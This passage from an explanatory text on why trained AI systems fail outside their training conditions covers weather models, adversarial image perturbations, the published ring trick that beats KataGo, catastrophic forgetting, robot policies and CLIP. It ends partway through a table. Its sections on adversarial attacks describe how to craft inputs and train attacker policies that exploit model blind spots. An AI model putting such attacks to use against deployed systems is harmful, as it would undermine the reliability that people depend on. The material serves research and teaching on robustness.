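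They also found that stronger winds went with lower pressures in the forecasts almost as consistently as in the operational analysis. The rank correlation between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. This correlation is a looser requirement than the balance that FourCastNet broke, because it doesn't show whether the wind is right for the pressure at each distance from the centre.

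If the training target is the problem, training on better measurements of storms should help. WeatherNext Cyclones learns from an international record of cyclone positions and strengths as well as from ERA5. The reviews published with Alet (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe significant improvements over existing systems, especially for storm intensity and rapid strengthening. Google's *Ask a Scientist* says the model's forecasts helped the US National Hurricane Center warn that Hurricane Melissa would grow from Category 1 to Category 5. This is useful evidence about rapid strengthening but little evidence about unprecedented strength, because the historical record already contains many Category 5 storms.

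Another remedy is to combine trained and physics-based models. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe hybrids in which a physics-based model is steered towards a trained model's forecast of large-scale patterns but calculates the local detail from its own equations. These hybrids keep much of the trained model's accuracy over several days and still produce the full range of local extremes.

### What is still disputed

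Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation, but they show that any such limit did not make the trained models worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat in 2022. They studied one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly enough to provide many examples. Their results do not show how the models would handle rainfall, or a cyclone stronger than any in the training data.

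None of the four studies retrained a probabilistic model without extreme events, which would be the most direct test. If such a model still gave a realistic chance of a Category 5 storm after training only on weaker ones, the choice of loss function would matter more than the FourCastNet results suggest. If all its forecasts stayed near the strongest storm in its data, its probabilities would be wrong for the events people most need warning of. The models are also changing quickly. According to Google's *Release notes* (2026), the company retired the WeatherGen forecasts in July 2026 and at the end of August launched WeatherNext 3, which takes in live satellite images.

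## How can a superhuman player lose to a simple trick?

People can deliberately search for inputs that a trained system handles badly. Researchers call these adversarial inputs. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers later used the same kind of search to find a way to beat one of the world's strongest Go programs.

### Many small changes add up

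Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with a linear model, which uses a weighted sum as the spam filter did. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective attack raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m,

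change in score = ε × m × n

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.1, and each pixel changes by 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. That can turn a probability of 0.7% into 99.3%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel has changed by less than three of the usual 256 shades. With only 100 pixels, the same changes would move the score by 0.1.

Random changes to a model's inputs mostly cancel out. If 10,000 inputs each change by 0.01 in a random direction and every weight has size 0.1, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth as much as if every change pushed it the same way. A model can therefore work well on a grainy photograph and still fail on changes that someone has calculated from its weights.

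Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed each pixel by 0.25. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though nonlinear, are close to linear because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the same amount in that direction. A network that classified the digits 0 to 9 got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

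*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This contradicts the argument as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. But the effects of small input changes can still add up when a network's response is nonlinear, provided the nonlinearities don't cancel the overall trend, so this accumulation may explain much of the attack's effect.

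### Fragile features that really predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the cause in the data. In the paper's terms, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Photographs contain faint patterns that are useful but not robust. Networks learn these patterns for the same reason they learn shortcuts, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing. Unlike the scanner mark in the X-ray example, these patterns can still help predict the correct label on new photographs, as long as nobody tampers with them.

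To test this, the researchers slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10 until a trained network gave each one a different, randomly chosen label. They then treated that label as correct, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

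The second network learned something about real cats from the changes, which suggests that they did not exploit only quirks of the first network. The linear argument alone would not predict this result. It explains how small changes add up, but they could do so without carrying information about another class. The result also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since separately trained networks can learn the same fragile features.

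Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other causes exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues separated two kinds of adversarial image in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) by training four more copies of a network with different random seeds. If an image altered to fool the first network also changed the copies' outputs, the attack had probably used features that all the networks shared. If the copies' outputs barely changed, the attack had probably exploited a blind spot in the first network's weights. When the researchers allowed only very small changes to the image, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited blind spots. With larger changes, most used shared features.

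Errors from these blind spots were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images designed to fool only one network, about 86% went back to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. So neither account covers every case. They also partly answer different questions, since one concerns how tiny changes can have a large effect and the other why some of those changes work on many networks.

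### Training on the attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training. Instead of the average loss on the training examples, it lowers

average over examples of [the highest loss on any allowed change to the example]

The procedure searches for a damaging change to each training image, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the digit network's error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise of the same size added, that error was still 86% to 90%, which fits the calculation above.

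Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 8 of 255 steps. Its resistance broke down at about 32 steps. The formula depends on a list of allowed changes and, like a formal proof of robustness, gives no reason to expect protection against changes outside that list.

A game-playing program seems to have a better chance, because in training it always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it.

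### The rules behind the mistake

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent fills their group's last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill the liberties of each other's groups.

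KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs likely moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then tries promising moves and runs the network on the resulting positions. Each step of this search is called a visit. The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself, whereas people wrote most of Deep Blue's rules for judging positions.

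Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first version learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this version lost all 1,000 test games.

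A new attacker trained against the repaired program found a different trick. The attacker builds a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo's network keeps treating the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere instead of defending it. When the attacker fills the last liberty, it captures the whole ring, which decides the game. Amateurs can learn to see the danger in time.

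The new attacker also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but it relies on the same network to suggest moves and judge positions. If the network misjudges the ring in every position before the capture, the search may not detect the problem until it reaches the capture. In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

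The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a weak Go player, losing to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but a person can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Playing unaided on a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

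A 2026 match gives a sense of how large that advantage is. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes how Shin, the world's strongest professional, received two free stones and extra time against KataGo to make the chances roughly equal. Shin won two games to one with ordinary play. KataGo is far stronger than people in normal games, yet a much weaker player than Shin could still beat it while giving it nine stones.

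### Why the ring is hard to judge

Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have also used the trick themselves against several more.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), Wu said that nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge these positions. He suggested that they learn rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. For example, players often decide whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can cut apart the stones around it. But in a ring, those stones are also connected through the rest of the ring, so the eye can be real. This confuses people too, but they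 usually understand it once someone explains it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake inside the network by comparing its activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed on one and broken on the other. A few parts of the 26th layer reacted very differently to the two boards. Later training against the attack changed the same parts, so they are probably related to the weakness, but the finding does not show which other rings the network will misjudge.

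### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's own training run began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring under attack. The original attacker then did steadily worse, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing a ring.

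Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. For each defended program, they trained new attackers:

| Defended program | Type of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
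| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research institute FAR.AI. Between the December and May versions, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. A different attacker played against each version, so the higher percentage against the May version does not mean it was weaker.

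For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to win again, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier attackers in the series, but the last attacker still won 42% of games, using rings with a different group of stones inside. That difference hardly matters to a person defending against the trick. The training did help against a separately trained attacker, which almost always lost once the program had 4,096 visits.

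The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so most of its layers combined information only from neighbouring points. Some people suspected that this made a long ring hard to recognise, so Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A new attacker beat it in 78% of games, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation, though a larger transformer might do better.

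The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. But the rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that this rule almost never affects the best move, and that the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless in real games. The network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes. The mistake involves only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than the mistake with the ring.

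Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that learning to resist a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help. The developer's comments suggest this could take a long time, because rings vary in their size, their eyes, their liberties and the groups inside and outside them, and these can combine in an enormous number of ways. Each attacker also tends to settle on one or two weaknesses and leave the rest undiscovered.

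### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from mixing convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker succeeded 70.44% of the time against a convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Both were fairly small networks trained on human games, and the researchers did not retrain the attacker against either. Retraining the attacker had restored much of its success against KataGo.

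In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the examples will always miss some combination of ring and surrounding groups. In August, the KataGo project released a major new network based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses KataGo, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but only training an attacker against the network would show how well it resists the trick.

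### Average strength and the worst case

A strong average can hide a rare failure, as with Bhatia's puzzle solver, and in a game an opponent can make that failure common. If rings of this kind decided one ordinary game in 100,000 and KataGo lost all of those games, its average results would barely suffer. But an opponent who could create a ring in nearly every game would win nearly every game. Strong play against normal opponents therefore puts almost no limit on how badly a system can do against one who exploits its failures.

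Self-play's failure to remove the weakness is more surprising, since each side has an incentive to exploit the other's mistakes. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in KataGo's training, both sides use the same network. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, that rating gives the ring's owner no reason to defend it and the opponent no reason to attack it. The ring is rarely captured, so the network gets few examples that would correct the error. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, but they did not test a different way of training. As far as Wang and colleagues know, human players had not exploited the weakness either, despite using KataGo for years.

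Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues chose Go because its programs seemed relatively easy to defend: they are far stronger than people, the game has few legal moves, and training already involves an opponent. Their results make it hard to assume that a system will become robust just by getting better on average.

### When is it enough that failures are rare?

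These positions hardly ever occur unless someone looks for them, so for many uses the weakness matters little. A student who reviews games with KataGo will rarely meet such a ring, and a wrong analysis would do little harm. Accidental changes to images are also unlikely to have the effect of a deliberate attack. In the linear example, random noise would have to move the score by a hundred times its typical amount to match the attack.

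The rarity of a failure offers much less protection when somebody gains from finding it, as a spammer or a smuggler would. Keeping the system secret may not help, because an attacker can develop a trick on an open system and then try it on a closed one. A rare failure can also become common suddenly. Before 2022 almost nobody knew how to beat KataGo with a ring, and now anyone can study the published games.

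Even without an attacker, rare failures matter if a system runs often enough and each failure does serious harm. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes a dangerous mistake on one ordinary image in 100 million. If 10,000 cars each process ten images a second, the fleet will make such a mistake about every 17 minutes.

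## Why does skill at one task not carry over to another?

KataGo's network evaluates most Go positions better than any person can, but it has no skill at chess. Training changes a weight only when the change affects the loss on the training examples. In the four-word spam filter, for example, the weight for "minutes" stayed at zero until a message containing that word arrived. Similarly, training pushes a Go network to represent only what helps it predict moves and winners in Go. The network learns features and habits that lower its loss on that task, and whether any of them suit another task is largely a matter of luck.

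### One algorithm, three networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a general learning method can produce narrow skills. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from self-play. They kept the network's structure and nearly all the settings the same for the three games, changing only the encoding of boards and moves, which followed from the rules, and the amount of random exploration.

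AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training in chess, and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two hours of training in shogi, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. In 100-game matches after full training, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest, and it beat Elmo 90 times and lost 8.

However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights each time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. Someone would have to replace its input and output layers, which differ between the games, before it could play Go at all. Only the learning procedure, which people had written, carried over from one game to another.

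### Learning the levels instead of the game

Skill can also fail to carry over within a single game. In 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small network and with a deeper one:

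| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the agents solved almost all of those levels but failed on a third of new ones. Training on more levels narrowed the gap, and the deeper network needed far fewer of them. Replacing some of the agents' moves with random ones during training also helped, probably because it kept them from relying on memorised sequences of moves.

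The number of training levels agents need to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones varies greatly between games. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels.

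They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in the Atari games that were then a standard test. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Extra levels help only with things that differ between them, which in the moved-coin experiment did not include the coin's position.

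### Forgetting the first task

If a skill doesn't carry over, developers can train the same network on the second task. This often destroys the first skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989.

Even a model with two weights can lose its skill at one task when it is trained on another. Suppose the model predicts a café bill as w₁ × coffees + w₂ × cakes, where a coffee costs £2 and a cake £4. Both weights start at zero. The first task is to price orders of one coffee, and training sets the weights to 2 and 0. The second task is to price orders of one coffee and one cake. The model first predicts £2 instead of £6, and gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach 4 and 2. The model now predicts the £6 bill correctly, but it predicts £4 for a coffee on its own. Weights of 2 and 4 would have suited both tasks, but the loss on the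 second task is the same for any two weights that add up to 6.

One remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training. Another protects important weights. The methods that *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews include a penalty on changing them, so that training minimises

loss on the new task + λ × sum over weights of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

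A weight's importance measures how sharply the old task's loss rises when that weight changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The table shows what each remedy does in the café, with λ and the importance of every weight that the old task used set to 1:

| Order of tasks | Remedy | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Bill for a coffee (should be £2) | Bill for a coffee and a cake (should be £6) |
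|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then both | None | 4 | 2 | £4 | £6 |
| Coffee, then both | Protect weights | 2 | 4 | £2 | £6 |
| Coffee, then both | Replay | 2 | 4 | £2 | £6 |
| Both, then coffee | None | 2 | 3 | £2 | £5 |
| Both, then coffee | Protect weights | 2.5 | 3 | £2.50 | £5.50 |
| Both, then coffee | Replay | 2 | 4 | £2 | £6 |

Protection works perfectly in the first order because the coffee task never used the cake weight, so that weight is free to change. In the second order, both weights matter to the old task, and the model ends up slightly wrong about everything. It could have lowered the coffee weight and raised the cake weight by the same amount without changing the old bill, but the penalty treats each weight separately. *SPARS* (2026) describes this as a general feature of conventional methods of this type.

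Larger experiments show a similar trade-off. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on a series of handwritten-digit tasks but slightly hindered learning new ones. New learning suffered more in *RECALL* (2026), which gave a robot policy new demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes. With EWC, the policy succeeded 90.8% of the time on the old tasks but only 32.0% on the tasks with new data. Full replay reached 49.2% on the tasks with new data and 72.4% overall, compared with 61.4% overall for EWC. If the overall figure is a plain average, as it seems to be for EWC, replay also preserved the old skills better, at about 96%.

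Replay is therefore usually the better choice when the old data are available. *SPARS* notes that memory limits and privacy rules can prevent replay, as they might for a hospital that cannot keep its patients' scans. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds, through mathematical analysis, that even replaying all the old data doesn't always prevent forgetting, and that learning the task with the clearer signal first can help.

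### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of force

A system might still learn something from one task that makes a related task easy. Kepler accurately described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

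A network with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as

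F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

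The same paper suggests what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on records of the board game Othello nearly always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, so a network could predict legal moves without reconstructing the board correctly.

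Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network, so it can destroy the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network as it was, and fitted only a linear readout, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They tested this on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range:

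| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The raw positions alone gave a much weaker result, so the network must have done much of the force calculation itself. Fine-tuning weakened its internal signals for speed and distance but not those for mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. If they are right, the failure is largely catastrophic forgetting.

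This is good evidence that the network had learned something about force. But it doesn't show that the network used it to predict orbits, since a readout can pick up signals that don't affect the output. Narrow data also doesn't easily explain the strange formulas, because the stars in Vafa and colleagues' 9,000 systems varied in mass. Fine-tuning the whole network is a standard way to adapt a model, so a team that did this would still have got a bad predictor of force.

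Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace part of the problem to the original model's design in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues trained new models on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions the models could see. A model that saw 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly (R² of about 0.9). A model that saw two positions, which are enough to apply Newton's equations, represented the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999).

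However, the models that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A team that chose the model with the best predictions would therefore have chosen one that represented force less well.

### Robots after a change of camera

Robot arms are a more practical test, since the camera in a workshop may move while the job stays the same. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They handle a wider range of tasks than a chess network, but developers usually fine-tune them on particular ones.

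Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on a standard set of simulated tasks, such as picking up a tin of soup, and then changed one condition at a time. *RoboSeed* (2026) applied the same kinds of change to a newer policy. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten policies and the newer one:

| Policy | Standard conditions | Changed camera | Changed starting pose of the arm | Changed lighting | Objects moved or added |
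|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Policy in *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | – |

Robot policies handle new lighting better than a new camera position. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) suggests this is because moving the camera changes the relation between where an object appears in the image and where the arm has to go, while changing the lighting does not. The six open models it tested averaged 58% with a changed camera and 60% with a changed robot. The most robust model ranked below several others under standard conditions.

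Fei and colleagues found that many policies could ignore extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised its position. When the researchers changed the instruction from one object to another in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction. If each training scene is paired with only one task, a policy can identify the task from the image alone, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

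Newer policies have improved, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the *LIBERO-Plus* changes and 96.2% when the arm started in a new pose, but only 60.9% with a changed camera. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved the camera before the arm began to act. Success fell from 68.2% to 1.3% for a policy called X-VLA and from 79.5% to 51.3% for π0.5, but only from 72.5% to 68.8% for HiMem-WAM. When they changed the scene halfway through a task, all 14 policies they tested did worse, by 11 to 26 percentage points. Moving the target was the most harmful change for 11 of them.

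Designing for a particular change can nearly remove its effect. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) introduces a policy built to work with different camera arrangements. In simulation, the policy lost 0.8 percentage points at new camera positions, while π0.5 lost 16.

### What predicts transfer

Skill carries over best when two tasks depend on the same quantities and the system has learned those quantities correctly. For example, a model that has learned a café's true prices, £2 for a coffee and £4 for a cake, correctly predicts a bill of £16 for two coffees and three cakes, even if it has never seen such an order. Another model, trained only on orders of one coffee and one cake, has learned a price of £3 for each. It predicts those orders correctly because the total is still £6, but it predicts £15 for the larger order. A few training orders with different proportions of coffee and cake would have forced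 it to learn the true prices.

Real systems also benefit from shared structure. FourCastNet, for example, learned about strong storms in one ocean and predicted them in another. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports blind, randomised trials on simulated and real robots. Policies first trained on many handling tasks were more successful and robust than single-task ones, and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

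How well a network represents the underlying situation also helps predict transfer. Vafa and colleagues gave their Othello networks new tasks, such as deciding which colour had more pieces. The networks whose earlier answers depended most closely on the true board learned these tasks better. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, found something similar with Rubik's Cubes. Networks that had also been trained to predict the cube's state gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. The more accurately the researchers could read the cube's state from a network's internal activity, the more the network gained.

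Variety in training helps, but it has to include the kind of change the system will face. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0, but π0 still succeeded in only 15.8% of tasks when the camera moved. Even varying the camera may not be enough for a delicate task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot trained with several camera positions put headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts when the camera was in a new position. Training it to choose consistent actions from different views raised this to 14, and the same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. The headphones required much finer alignment, and depth was hard to judge from the new angle.

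## Does broader training make failures rarer or easier to foresee?

The broadest models learn from hundreds of millions of images or from a large part of the text on the web, so their training covers far more varied conditions than that of any single-task system. There is fairly good evidence that this makes failures rarer. There is only weak evidence that it makes the remaining failures easier to predict, and some evidence suggests that it makes them harder to predict.

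### CLIP and the variety of its images

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a list of possible labels and picks the closest. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the replicated test by Recht and colleagues, while CLIP models lost about 6.

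To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, researchers compare each model with the line that ImageNet models follow:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the line predicts

For example, the line Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that a model that scores 75% on the old test will score about 63% on the new one. If the model scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is 6 points.

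CLIP differed from the ImageNet models in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes. Earlier work had already ruled out the size of the training set, which moves models along the line but not off it. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network to match the photographs with this text and another to predict the usual labels. Both stayed close to the ImageNet line. They also trained a network on 15 million more varied Flickr photographs without a language model, using the captions only to look up class names. It did about as well as a network trained in the style of CLIP on the same photographs. CLIP's loss function and its use of text at test time also contributed little or nothing.

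That left the variety of the images as the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, because developers can collect varied images from the web without labeling them consistently. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the exact cause an open question. Variety is also a loose explanation, since it does not identify which images protect a model against which changes.

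### General and specialist models in medical imaging

A broader model can do worse than a specialist on a particular task. *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (2025) compared a general model with specialists on medical image segmentation. The specialists did better on fine detail and on images like those in their training data, but the general model did better on difficult, unfamiliar images, including some on which a specialist could fail completely.

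*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general models with medical specialists that take an image and a written question. The specialists had the clearest advantage when neither model had been adapted and the images were of a type the specialist had trained on. After light adaptation, the general models often matched or beat the specialists, and they may transfer better to unfamiliar types of image. Broader training may not be the only reason, because current specialists also tend to be small and are not designed for reasoning.

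Specialists remain very accurate at their own tasks. *Super-Generalist* (2026) gives the example of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method, but notes that moving a specialist to a new task often means labelling new scans and retraining from scratch.

Whether a specialist or a general model fails less often depends on what share of the cases it meets are unfamiliar. Suppose a specialist misreads 2% of familiar scans and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while a general model misreads 4% and 20%. With these invented figures, the specialist makes fewer mistakes as long as fewer than about one in eleven scans are unfamiliar.

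### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Developers often turn a broad model into a single-task one by fine-tuning it, which can remove some of the robustness it gained from its broad training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with linear probing, which keeps the learned features fixed and trains only the last layer.

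The café from the previous section can show the difference. Suppose broad training has produced a feature that computes any bill correctly as 2 × coffees + 4 × cakes. The new task is to predict loyalty points, at 3 points per pound, by multiplying that feature by a new weight that starts at zero. All the new training examples are orders for coffee:

| Method | Coffee weight in the feature | Cake weight in the feature | New weight | Points for a coffee (should be 6) | Points for a cake (should be 12) |
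|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
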